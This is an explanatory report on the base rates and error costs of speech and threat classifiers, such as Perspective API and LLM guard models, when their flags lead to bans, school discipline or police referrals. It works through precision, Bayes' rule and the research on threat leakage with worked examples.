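# Base rates and error costs when speech classifiers trigger sanctions against people

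## What changes when a speech classifier is used against the speaker?

A speech classifier is software that gives text or transcribed speech a score or a label such as "toxic" or "threat". Websites adopted these classifiers because they received more comments than moderators could read, and scores let moderators start with the worst. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has run since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, reports a peak of 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, though other tools have adopted the same approach.

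Scores of this kind are now also used in decisions about the people who wrote the text. A platform may ban an account, a school may discipline a pupil, and an AI company may report a user to the police. The same software can order a moderator's review queue, where a small error wastes a minute of the moderator's time. An error that leads to a ban or a police report harms the writer instead.

### How text becomes a flag

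Speech classifiers are usually trained on comments that people have rated. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how crowd workers rated comments for Perspective's toxicity model on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the surrounding conversation, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. The instructions defined a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, or if it was somewhat likely for some other reason to make someone leave the discussion. Training adjusts a statistical model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the model can then score comments that nobody has rated. Its scores in effect reflect which words and word combinations tend to occur in comments that people disliked.

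Merging several raters' judgments into a single label hides their disagreement. In the toxicity test set of *Venire* (2024), a system that sends contested comments to panels of moderators, five raters split 3 to 2 on 30% of the comments. One changed vote would have reversed the "correct" label on any of these. Harmful posts are also hard to find, since they make up no more than 3% of tweets, according to a figure cited in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022). Dataset builders therefore search for likely keywords, which gives their collections a higher share of toxic posts than a real forum has.

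The trained model returns a number between 0 and 1. For Perspective, this number estimates how likely a reader is to perceive the comment as toxic, not how bad the comment is, so a crude insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat.

To act on the number, somebody has to pick a threshold score at or above which the system raises a flag. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) lists usual thresholds of 0.5 or 0.6 for several common classifiers, while Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers using values such as 0.7 for Perspective, often without reporting them. None of these values follows from the mathematics. Raising the threshold flags fewer innocent messages but misses more real cases. Mark Zuckerberg promised such a change in January 2025, when he said that Meta's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate's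 Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025).

A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance only if the classifier is calibrated, so that about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 turn out to be real. Perspective's scores are not calibrated. Jigsaw normalised them against a collection that was half toxic and half not, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that no real body of text has that mix. Participants in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) disagreed with Perspective's verdict in half of the cases, even with the threshold at 0.9 or higher.

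Large language models now do the same job differently. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier has to infer the rule from thousands of labelled examples and never receives the written policy as input. With the newer kind, the operator supplies the policy together with the message, and the model generates a chain of reasoning and then a verdict. The operator can change the rule by editing the policy instead of retraining the model. *LPG* (2026) describes one such guard model (a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe). Its output analyses the writer's intent, then covers the policy items that seem relevant, and ends in "safe" or in "unsafe" with the numbers of the violated items. OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its reasoning model. Because reasoning is slow and expensive,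 the company first runs small, fast classifiers and then applies the reasoning model to the content they flag.

The new design still uses a threshold. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the version studied at Meta, in which the model estimates p, the probability that a post violates the policy, and the system flags the post when p ≥ τ. Engineers choose τ on a set of labelled posts to hit a target for precision, for the share of violations caught, or for cost. The design also still relies on human labels. Policy staff label a few hundred examples by hand, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers to produce more.

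Models that write out their reasoning before giving a label have a calibration problem, because the reasoning usually already contains the conclusion. Their scores therefore cluster near 0 or 1, even in doubtful cases. The Meta team used several methods to spread the scores out, including averaging over separate runs. Without some such correction, a score of 0.99 may add little information beyond the label itself.

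### One joke, from score to sanction

Suppose a player loses an online match and types to a teammate, "I'm going to kill you tomorrow lol". The two are friends and have lunch together the next day. A classifier like Perspective scores only that sentence, without the match, the friendship or the teasing that came before it. If the threat score is 0.82 and the threshold is 0.7, the system flags the message, but nothing has happened to the player yet.

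What happens next depends on a second system. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and separate enforcement software that determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Most removals of posts and accounts happen automatically, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. If the joke does go to a reviewer, she will probably dismiss it in seconds if she can see the whole chat log, but she may well not if she sees only the sentence and the 0.82 score.

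If a human reviewer confirms the flag, a rule turns that decision into a sanction. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, a first strike for most violations brings a warning, and further strikes can remove features for increasingly long periods. After five strikes, according to Meta's *Disabling accounts*, the user may face further 30-day bans on posting or lose the account. For some violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, the user can lose it immediately. On a gaming platform, the sanction may come before any human review. In a press release, Jigsaw described how FACEIT, one of Europe's largest gaming platforms, used the toxicity score to warn or ban players. FACEIT saw 20% fewer toxic messages, which is a real benefit to the other players, but a human moderator reviews a ban only if the player appeals.

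If the friend had typed the same words into a school account or a chatbot, the flag might have gone to a head teacher or a company's safety team, and from there to the police. In Tennessee, monitoring a student's writing led to an arrest.

| Sanction | What the speaker loses | Can anyone undo it? | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or demoted post | The audience for one message | Yes, by restoring the post | Software |
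| Warning or strike | Little at first, but it counts towards later penalties | Yes, by deleting the strike | Software or a platform reviewer |
| Suspended or disabled account | Contacts, purchases, sometimes income | Partly: the account can come back, the lost time cannot | Software or a platform reviewer |
| School discipline | Class time and standing | Partly: a record or a reputation may remain | School staff |
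| Referral to the police | Privacy, and control over where the words go | Hardly: other agencies may hold copies | Company or school staff |
| Police visit or involuntary psychiatric hold | Safety at home, or liberty for hours or days | No, although the person goes free | Police officers and clinicians |
| Arrest | Liberty, and possibly a clean record | No: a court can drop the case, not the night in a cell | Police, then prosecutors and courts |

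Further down the table, the decision also passes to people who know less about the classifier. A reviewer at the platform may know that 0.82 is a middling score and that the classifier is bad at recognizing jokes, while a police officer may hear only that a safety system detected a threat. Companies do tend to require human review before the most serious steps. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* reports that under Meta's plan for more AI enforcement, humans keep a large role in reports to law enforcement and in account appeals.

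### Counting the mistakes

Any message that goes through a classifier ends in one of four ways, since it is either a real case or an innocent one, and the system either flags it or does not. Take an invented batch of 1,000 messages of which 100 are real threats. (The base rate, the share that really are what the classifier looks for, is thus 10%.)

| | Real threat | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
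| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Three measures come out of these counts:

- False positive rate, the share of innocent messages that the system flags: 45 / 900 = 5%.
- Sensitivity, the share of real threats that it flags, which computer scientists call recall: 80 / 100 = 80%.
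- Precision, the share of flagged messages that are real threats: 80 / 125 = 64%.

The player's joke is one of the 45 false flags. Before he types, the false positive rate matters to him because it is the chance that an innocent message will be flagged. A reviewer or officer who already holds a flagged message needs to know how likely it is to be a real threat, which only precision measures. In this batch, the system flags 5% of innocent messages, yet 36% of its flags are wrong. Concluding from a 5% false positive rate that 95% of flagged writers are guilty confuses the two measures.

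Unlike the false positive rate, precision also depends on the share of threats in the batch. If the same classifier is given 500 threats and 500 innocent messages, it flags 400 of the threats and 25 of the innocent messages. The false positive rate is still 5%, but precision rises to 94%. A vendor who tests on an evenly mixed collection can therefore report a much higher precision than customers will see. When fewer than one in ten messages are threats, precision falls below the 64% in the table.

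Published results often give only part of the information needed to calculate the false positive rate. In one task reported by Liu and colleagues, a small language model trained with their best method had a sensitivity of 71% and a precision of 54%, so nearly half of its flags were wrong. Calculating the false positive rate from those figures also requires the base rate in the test data. On another task, a change in how the researchers extracted the model's score raised the share of violations caught at 90% precision from 5% to 59%. A model's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on the set-up around it.

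Which error matters more depends on a person's relation to the system. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed a standard information sheet for machine learning models, uses surveillance as an example. The people who run a surveillance system may care most about a low rate of misses, while the people being watched may care most about a low false positive rate.

### From messages to people

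All the counts above are of messages, but a sanction falls on a person, and a person writes thousands of messages. Suppose a much better classifier has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and someone writes 5,000 innocent messages in a year. On average, the classifier would falsely flag five of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%, so nearly every innocent person who writes that much would be flagged at least once a year.

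In practice, a classifier's errors cluster on people whose ordinary writing resembles the abusive examples in its training data, such as people with a dark sense of humour or speakers of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. Other people may go years without a flag. This matters for strike systems, which treat repetition as evidence of bad conduct, because five strikes may be five offences or the same mistake made five times about one person. A test on shuffled comments cannot show which has happened, because it does not record who wrote each comment.

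The labels are also mismatched to this use. Perspective's raters judged whether a comment was rude or likely to drive people out of a discussion, but a head teacher or a police officer wants to know whether the writer meant it. A classifier could match the raters perfectly and still have no measured accuracy in identifying whether people meant what they wrote.

Newer systems can take in more context. Liu and colleagues' example prompt has fields for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. If recent posts show two friends teasing each other, they might well keep the system from misclassifying the joke. But a person's country or popularity could also influence how the system classifies their words, so the extra context needs separate testing.

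The information sheet for Perspective's toxicity model, printed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, includes the warning "Not intended to make judgments about specific individuals" and also rules out fully automated moderation. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, advised against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". Rieder and Skop report that its documentation also listed "character judgment" among the uses to avoid, meaning that a site should not attach scores to users' profiles, and gave privacy as the reason. The warning about errors dates from an older generation of models and may weaken as models improve, but the warning about profiles does not depend on accuracy.

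Reversibility also matters. A platform that wrongly hides a post can restore it that afternoon, so a site owner could reasonably accept that 36% of the flags in the table are wrong, since each mistake takes a moderator a few seconds and briefly delays the writer. But nobody can undo a night someone spends in a cell because of a wrong flag. If a school or a company forwards the same flags to the police without changing the threshold, it applies a tolerance for error that somebody chose for hiding posts.

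## If real threats are rare, how many flagged people are false alarms?

In the batch of 1,000 messages above, one message in ten was a real threat, and 36% of the flags were wrong. People who are planning an attack are far rarer than one in ten, so when a system looks for them, a larger share of its flags will be wrong. Suppose an AI company has one million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. Its classifier gives one verdict per user, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, a fiftieth of the rate in the earlier batch.

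The classifier flags nine of the ten attackers. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 other users, which is about 1,000 people. Of the 1,009 people flagged, nine are attackers, so precision is 0.9%.

This classifier's accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, is 99.9%. A program that never flagged anyone would score higher, at 99.999%, because it would make only ten mistakes. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes the general pattern that, when the event is rare, precision can collapse while accuracy and sensitivity still look good.

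Making the classifier sensitive enough to catch all ten attackers would raise precision only to 1.0%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would help much more, raising precision to 8%, though 100 innocent people would still be on the list. A flag would be more likely right than wrong only if the classifier made fewer than nine false flags in the whole million.

### The calculation as a formula

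Write π for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and q for the false positive rate. Among N people there are πN real cases, and the classifier flags sπN of them. There are also (1 − π)N innocent people, and it flags q(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the true flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given a threat into the probability of a threat given a flag. With π = 0.00001, s = 0.9 and q = 0.001, the result is again 0.9%.

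The same rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that a case is real divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × s/q

The factor s/q is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the classifier flags a real case than an innocent one. Here it is 900. The odds that a randomly chosen user is an attacker are about 1 to 100,000, and a flag raises them to 900 to 100,000, or about 1 to 111. So the flag is strong evidence, but a flagged user is still almost certainly innocent.

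For a flag to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio must be (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) works this out for the software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit a violent offence if released before trial. The required ratio is 32 at a base rate of 3%, 99 at 1%, and about 100,000 for the company's users. Pollanen puts the ratios of existing court tools at roughly 2 to 6, so the company's invented classifier has a higher ratio than those tools. The bound also applies to human judgment, because the derivation doesn't depend on how the flag was produced.

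### Adding a second review

The company could reduce false alarms by having someone check the list before acting on it. Suppose the reviewer confirms 90% of the real attackers on the list and mistakenly confirms 5% of the innocent people. Suppose also that the reviewer's errors are independent of the classifier's. The last row of the table adds a second independent review with the same error rates.

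| Stage | Attackers on the list | Innocent people on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After one review | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| After two reviews | 7.3 | 2.5 | 74% |

The fractions are averages over many such lists. One review removes 950 innocent people, but about six out of seven people left on the list are still innocent. Each review also removes some of the real attackers. After two reviews, the process misses an average of 2.7 of the ten attackers, compared with one for the classifier alone.

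The 14% precision depends heavily on the reviewer's errors being independent of the classifier's. The reviewer must wrongly confirm only 5% of the people the classifier flagged by mistake, and these are harder cases than ordinary users. If the reviewer sees only the flagged sentences and confirms half of the false flags, about 500 innocent people stay on the list and precision falls to 1.6%. A reviewer with new information, such as the whole conversation, is more likely to make independent errors than a second classifier trained on similar data. Real reviewers' error rates have to be measured.

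### From errors per message to errors per person

The earlier example of a person who writes 5,000 innocent messages a year assumed a false positive rate of 0.1% per message. Suppose a school's software has a rate ten times lower, 0.01%. A student who writes the same number of innocent messages would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.9999^5000) of at least one false flag in a year, down from about 99%.

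In a school of 1,000 such students, that means about 500 false flags a year, spread over about 390 students. Even if one student is planning violence and the software catches that student, only about one in 390 flagged students is planning violence. To keep each innocent student's yearly risk of being flagged to 1%, the software would need a false positive rate of about 2 in a million messages.

These figures again assume independent errors. Suppose instead that the errors cluster, and the same 500 false flags all fall on 50 students who write horror stories or joke about death. Each of the 50 would then collect about ten false flags, and the other 950 students would get none. Far fewer students would come under suspicion than the independent calculation predicts.

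If errors are independent, only about one innocent student in 6,000 would collect five or more false flags in a year, so a school could reasonably find five flags alarming. In the school where errors cluster on certain students, about one innocent student in twenty collects that many. Both schools have the same false positive rate per message, so if a vendor publishes only that rate, a head teacher can't tell which school is hers. She would need the number of false flags per student.

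### Where the argument comes from

Psychologists worked through this problem in the 1950s for tests meant to detect conditions such as brain damage or psychosis. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide to illustrate the limits of predicting any infrequent event. The standard reference is Meehl and Rosen (1955), *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They held that a test should produce more correct decisions than the base rates alone. If 90% of a clinic's patients do not have a condition, a clinician who never diagnoses it is right 90% of the time, so a test has to be right more often than that. Nobody could check this for most published tests because base rates were "virtually never reported", as Meehl and Rosen complained.

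Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, worked through examples with a base rate of 10%. In one, a test identifies 80% of brain-damaged patients and misidentifies 15% of the others. A positive result is then more likely to be false than true, with a precision of 37% by the formula above. In another, a test detects 85% of psychotic patients and also misidentifies 15% of the others. It makes an average of 15 mistakes per 100 patients, while a clinician who called nobody psychotic would make ten.

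His third example is a revised index of schizophrenia that detects 20 percentage points more of the real cases but raises the false positive rate by 5 points. Among 100 patients, the revision finds two more real cases and adds 4.5 false ones. Lowering a classifier's threshold to catch more threats can likewise add more false alarms than real detections.

Meehl added that comparing total mistakes makes sense only if both kinds of error are equally serious, and that anyone who disagrees can weight them by a ratio. For threats of violence, they clearly are not equally serious. A classifier that makes more mistakes than a rule of flagging nobody may therefore still be worth having, depending on how much harm each kind of error does, but its precision stays low however the errors are weighted.

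*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that Meehl and Rosen had noticed their colleagues tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as if it were its predictive accuracy. With threats, this means inferring from "most attackers write like this" that "most people who write like this are attackers". The mistake is also common among people learning to build classifiers. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) measured it among students on an introductory machine learning course, and recommends using counts instead of percentages, a known remedy.

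Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968), in *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, applied the argument to confining mentally ill people because they might be dangerous. They assumed that one person in 1,000 will kill, and imagined an exceptionally good test that correctly classifies 95% of future killers and 95% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, the test flags 95 of the 100 future killers and 4,995 people who would never kill. In criminal law, society claims to prefer letting ten guilty people go free to making one innocent person suffer. Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl could not see how the same society could justify confining more than fifty harmless people to stop one killer.

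Computer security researchers took up this problem because of the workload that false alarms create. Intrusion detection systems monitor a network and raise an alarm when activity looks like an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 innocent events, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches a more realistic 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are real. But if the false alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, even a detector that catches every intrusion produces about 100 false alarms a day alongside two real ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real.

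Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. Several detectors in published tests had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for this scenario. A few, mostly ones that look for known attack patterns, came close to an acceptable rate, but Axelsson left open whether their results would hold outside the laboratory.

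False alarms also affect how people respond to later warnings. According to the article, no experiments had tested this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. In the million-user example, a safety team would see about 111 innocent people for each attacker. A team that has correctly dismissed a hundred flags in a row may well dismiss the next one too quickly, so false positives can cause missed attacks.

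Engineers still run into this problem. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They traced the excess to the base rate and recommended that such detectors either not generate alerts outright or at least pass them through another filter.

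### When the argument weakens

All the results so far depend on real threats being rare. The next table uses the company's same classifier (sensitivity 90%, false positive rate 0.1%) and changes only the group of people it examines.

| Real cases among the people examined | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 20 | 98% |

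The same software can be right about most of the people it flags if it examines only those already under suspicion. Suppose classmates report that a student has talked about a date and a weapon, and one such report in 100 turns out to be well founded. A flag from this classifier then raises the probability that the report is well founded from 1% to 90%.

However, that figure depends on the prior suspicion being highly informative. Livermore and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that people with paranoia kill at five times the ordinary rate, and found that their 95% test would still flag ten harmless people for every dangerous one. The false positive rate may also be much higher in a suspected group, because people are often reported for writing alarming things, which the classifier also responds to. With a false positive rate of 5% among reported students, precision in the example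 falls from 90% to 15%. If the classmates' report and the flag concern the same message, the flag may add little evidence.

The argument is also much weaker for common offences. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) cites another paper's estimate that about 5% of all accounts are abusive, and contrasts these with the accounts of child sexual abuse offenders, which are probably rarer by orders of magnitude. A classifier needs much lower error rates to reach the same precision on the rarer group. A platform's good record against spam or insults is therefore weak evidence that it can find people who plan violence. Pollanen sees a similar confusion in courts, where published evaluations often cover re-arrest for any offence (base rates of 20–30%) while judges worry about violent re-arrest (2–5%).

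The harm done by false alarms also depends on what happens after a flag. Pollanen restricts the argument to decisions that demand high confidence in an individual case, such as detention, and does not rule out prediction for milder interventions. If the company's 1,009 flags lead to ten-minute conversations with a counsellor, they take about 170 hours in total, and nine of them are with people planning an attack. Many people would consider that worthwhile. If armed officers go to each flagged person's home instead, they visit 1,000 innocent people. Precision is 0.9% in both cases. The counsellor conversations remain a milder intervention only if the notes from them stay out of police files.

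*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the low proportion of hackers among users and proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every flag or ignoring them all. For speech, waiting for further flags would help if each one brought new evidence. It would do little for the 50 students in the clustered school, because their later flags repeat the first error.

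### Why the base rate is usually unknown

The examples used an assumed figure of ten attackers, but a real company doesn't know how many it has. Axelsson also had to assume how often intrusions occur, and listed measuring this as future work.

When attackers are rare, investigating a random sample of users hardly helps to estimate how many there are. Suppose the company thoroughly investigates 10,000 people and finds no attackers. By the usual statistical rule for zero findings, there could still be up to about 300 attackers per million users. The classifier's precision would be 21% with 300 attackers per million and 0.9% with ten, and after an expensive study the company still could not tell which figure was closer to the truth.

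Checking only the flagged users takes less work than checking everyone, but it does not reveal how many attackers the classifier missed. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points to statistical methods called positive-unlabelled learning, which are designed for data where some cases are known positives and the negatives are unobserved. These methods include the base rate as an explicit quantity.

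The base rate also depends on what counts as a threat. Many users type threatening words, fewer mean them, and fewer still would act on them. A company can get a high base rate, and therefore high precision, by counting everyone who typed threatening words, and then cite that precision to justify a police referral that only makes sense for users who would act.

Intervention also hides whether a flag was a false alarm. When police visit a flagged person and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or there may never have been one to prevent. Pollanen treats the courtroom version of this problem as the strongest objection to the argument about pretrial tools. Researchers observe re-offending only among defendants whom judges released, so if judges detain the most dangerous ones, the true base rate is higher than the observed one. Pollanen replies that doubling the rate from 3% to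 6% would lower the required likelihood ratio from 32 to about 16, still well above the 2 to 6 that the tools achieve. Pollanen also cites research in which releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by about half a percentage point, too little to bring the required ratio down to what the tools achieve.

Critics of the imagined company can reply in the same way. With a likelihood ratio of 900, a flag is more likely right than wrong only if more than about one user in 900 is an attacker, which would be about 1,100 of the million users. Anyone who treats the company's flags as probably correct is assuming there are at least about that many attackers, whether or not they have thought about it. Critics can judge whether 1,100 is believable without knowing the exact base rate.

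### Why a good test result does not carry over

Using an evenly mixed test set raised precision from 64% to 94% in the earlier batch of messages, and it overstates precision far more when real cases are very rare. The company's classifier would have a precision of 99.9% on a set that is half attackers and half innocent people, compared with 0.9% among the million users. Developers have a practical reason to use such sets, because a test with one threat per 100,000 messages would be very expensive to label. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision can mislead in this way when sampling has made the rare class more common than it really is, and recommends discussing false positives in relation to how common innocent cases are.

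The base rate can even change which of two systems is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images, then recalculated their precision for a stream in which 1% of the images are synthetic. An ensemble of several detectors had a precision of 13%, compared with 57% for one detector alone, because the ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high. The paper's main results had suggested the opposite practical conclusion.

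Some vendors instead report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. AUC does not change with the base rate, so it cannot show how often a flag is right. Pollanen estimates that for a tool with an AUC of 0.70, about 70% of flags are right when 50% of cases are real, 25% when 10% are real, and 10% when 3% are real.

Recalibrating the scores for the new setting makes them more accurate. A score of 0.009 describes a flagged user better than 0.999 does, and an officer who reads it may act differently. But as Pollanen proves, rescaling that keeps people in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each corresponding cut-off unchanged. The classifier can still flag the same 1,009 people as before.

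A buyer who knows the sensitivity and the false positive rate can put a realistic base rate into the formula and get a better estimate of precision than the vendor's headline figure. This assumes that both rates stay the same outside the test, which they may not if the innocent test messages were blander than what people really write. Small tests also measure the false positive rate imprecisely. A balanced set of 1,000 examples contains only 500 innocent ones, and a classifier that flags none of them could still have a false positive rate of 0.6%, which would mean 6,000 false flags among a million users.

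## Do threatening words show who will act?

The calculations so far have counted "real threats", but people who receive a threat flag may take it to mean that the text breaks a platform's rule, that sending it was a crime, or that its writer will commit violence. Each has its own base rate. In an invented example, a classifier flags 10,000 of a million messages, each sent by a different person.

| What people take the flag to mean | Real cases in the million | Real cases flagged | Precision |
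|---|---|---|---|
| The text breaks a rule | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| The text is a crime | 500 | 450 | 4.5% |
| The writer will commit violence | 5 | 4 | 0.04% |

The classifier finds 80–90% of the real cases in every row, but its precision falls sharply for crimes and attacks because they are much rarer than broken rules. A platform could truthfully report that nine in ten of its threat flags are correct, but a police officer who read that figure as the chance of violence would overestimate it by a factor of more than 2,000.

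A message can also signal danger without breaking a rule or using violent words. The day before the shooting at Taft Union High School in California, the attacker told a student several times not to come to school, according to CNA's *BTAM Lessons Learned From Incidents of Violence* (2026).

### How many attackers tell someone first

Researchers who study attacks call it leakage when someone tells a third party that they intend to harm a target. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) examined the histories of 170 people who carried out mass shootings in American public places between 1966 and 2019. It found leakage in 79 cases (46.5%). Only 35 people had mentioned a shooting, and the other 44 had threatened violence in more general terms. Leakage was far more common among attackers aged 20 or under (18 of 21) and those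 who attacked schools below college level (12 of 13).

The U.S. Secret Service's *Protecting America's Schools* (2019) covers 41 school attacks from 2008 to 2017 and examines 35 of the attackers in depth. Twenty-seven of the 35 (77%) had threatened their targets or shared their intention to attack, and 19 had done so in the two days before the attack.

Software that reads text would have missed much of this. Of the 79 people who leaked in Peterson and colleagues' data, 52 did so in person and only ten online, although many of the shootings happened before social media existed. The school attackers wrote more. About half had posted something worrying online, and 57% had sent worrying electronic messages to particular people. Even a written warning can come too late. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* identifies only one leaked message from the man who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018,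 posted about a minute beforehand.

### Why the figure does not work in reverse

The Secret Service found that 77% of school attackers had made threats or shared their plans. It examined only attackers, so its figures don't include the base rate needed to calculate what share of people who make threats will attack.

Riedman, in *Ep 59. Can AI and LLMs like ChatGPT assess school shooting threats?*, puts the number of threats against American schools at about 100,000 a year. The Secret Service studied 41 attacks from a ten-year period, or about four a year, and threats or shared plans preceded about three of those four. If every threat came from a different person, about one in 30,000 of those people would go on to attack. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different years, some people make many threats, and adults probably stopped some attacks. But even if ten times as many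 people would have attacked without intervention, the share would be only about one in 3,000.

The number of people making threats can also rise quickly after an attack. In the three weeks after the 2024 shooting at Apalachee High School in Georgia, police arrested more than 700 children and teenagers for allegedly threatening schools, according to a New York Times analysis cited by the COPS Office (2025), part of the US Justice Department. *Tick tock traitor* (Doctor, Keneally and Zoschak, 2026) found that violent online rhetoric against leading US public officials more than tripled between 2021 and 2025. Unless attacks on officials rose as fast, a typical violent post is now weaker evidence of danger than it was in 2021.

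Studies that follow up individual threats give much higher figures. Kerere, Cornell and colleagues (2025), in *Student attacks following a school threat assessment*, traced 14,126 cases in Florida in which a school had formally assessed a student's threat. An attack followed in 1,533 of those cases (10.9%), but only 38 cases (0.27%) involved a serious injury.

Part of the gap between one in nine and one in 30,000 comes from the kind of violence counted. Daviess (2026), in *BTAM*, a review of what happens after school threat assessments, describes another large study, in 166 schools across five states, with 234 cases of attempted violence. Of these attempts, 57 were averted, 102 caused no injury, 68 caused minor injuries and seven caused serious ones. The rest of the gap comes from selection, since schools assess students whom somebody has already found worrying. Software that scans every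 message a school's students write does not select students this way, so a vendor cannot apply the 10.9% to its own flags.

### The speaker's state of mind in American law

Whether a threat is a crime depends partly on the speaker's state of mind, which the text may not reveal. Colorado had convicted Billy Counterman of stalking the musician Coles Whalen through online messages, and the state courts had considered only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove the speaker was at least reckless for messages to count as "true threats", which the First Amendment does not protect. Reckless here means that he "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view his messages as threatening violence, as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Counterman v.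 Colorado (2023)*.

Evidence of recklessness is often outside the message. Whalen had repeatedly blocked Counterman, and each time he opened a new account and wrote to her again. A classifier that received only the text of his messages would have no record of the blocking.

Recklessness in this sense also concerns how others will take the words, and a speaker can be reckless without planning to carry out the threat. Someone who sends a stranger a death threat only to frighten her can be guilty of a crime while posing little physical danger. A person who tells a friend about a planned attack is far more dangerous, but may not have threatened anyone in the legal sense. A classifier trained to match court verdicts would therefore still be poor at identifying future attackers.

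### Jokes, lyrics, fiction and quotation

The sentence from the online match, "I'm going to kill you tomorrow", is neither a crime nor a sign of violence when friends are teasing each other, though a platform may still ban the wording. But *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* notes that leakage can take the form of a joke, and some of the school attackers' classmates told nobody because they thought the attacker was joking.

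The "I" in a song is usually a character. If the songwriter adds a former partner's name to a lyric and sends it to her, the lyric may become a threat, and the evidence for that is the name and the recipient.

Fiction complicates threat detection even when nobody is judging the writer. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) describes software that tagged threats in the speech of video clips, many of them from films. The software's first definition of a threat included giving orders. It marked 715 lines, and many of those were ordinary commands in film dialogue. It marked 129 when the definition was limited to threats of violence. Even a correctly tagged line of film dialogue is a character's threat, not evidence about the actor or the screenwriter.

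Quotation is harder still, because a woman who copies a death threat into a complaint to moderators writes the same words as the person who threatened her. In *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025) told the people labelling their posts not to count reports of violence as violent, and note that an earlier collection of YouTube comments differs on this. They also made the label depend on who is speaking. An ordinary user who writes that the United States should invade Canada and kill everyone has not made a threat under their rules, because he does not command an army, but the same sentence from the president could count as one.

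### Do human labellers agree?

Chen and colleagues had three trained coders label each of 30,000 posts from an incel forum, the social network Parler and political discussions on Reddit. A majority judged 243 posts violent. The coders disagreed about 676, so in at least 433 of those, only one coder saw violence. They disagreed about satire, hypothetical statements, how credible a threat was, and hyperbole such as "destroying" an opponent in a debate.

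They agreed completely on almost 98% of the posts, mostly because the great majority were plainly harmless. Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.48, which Chen and colleagues describe as moderate.

A tighter definition can produce much better agreement. *ThreatCore* (Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi, 2026) defines a threat as a statement meant to announce harm, injury or punishment to a target, mainly to intimidate or coerce. Two annotators using this definition on existing collections reached a kappa of 0.91 (on a related scale for two people). They rejected the labels on 453 of 666 "threatening" posts in a Twitter collection and 4,510 of 4,658 "judicial threats" in a Telegram collection, which included slogans such as "Lock her up!".

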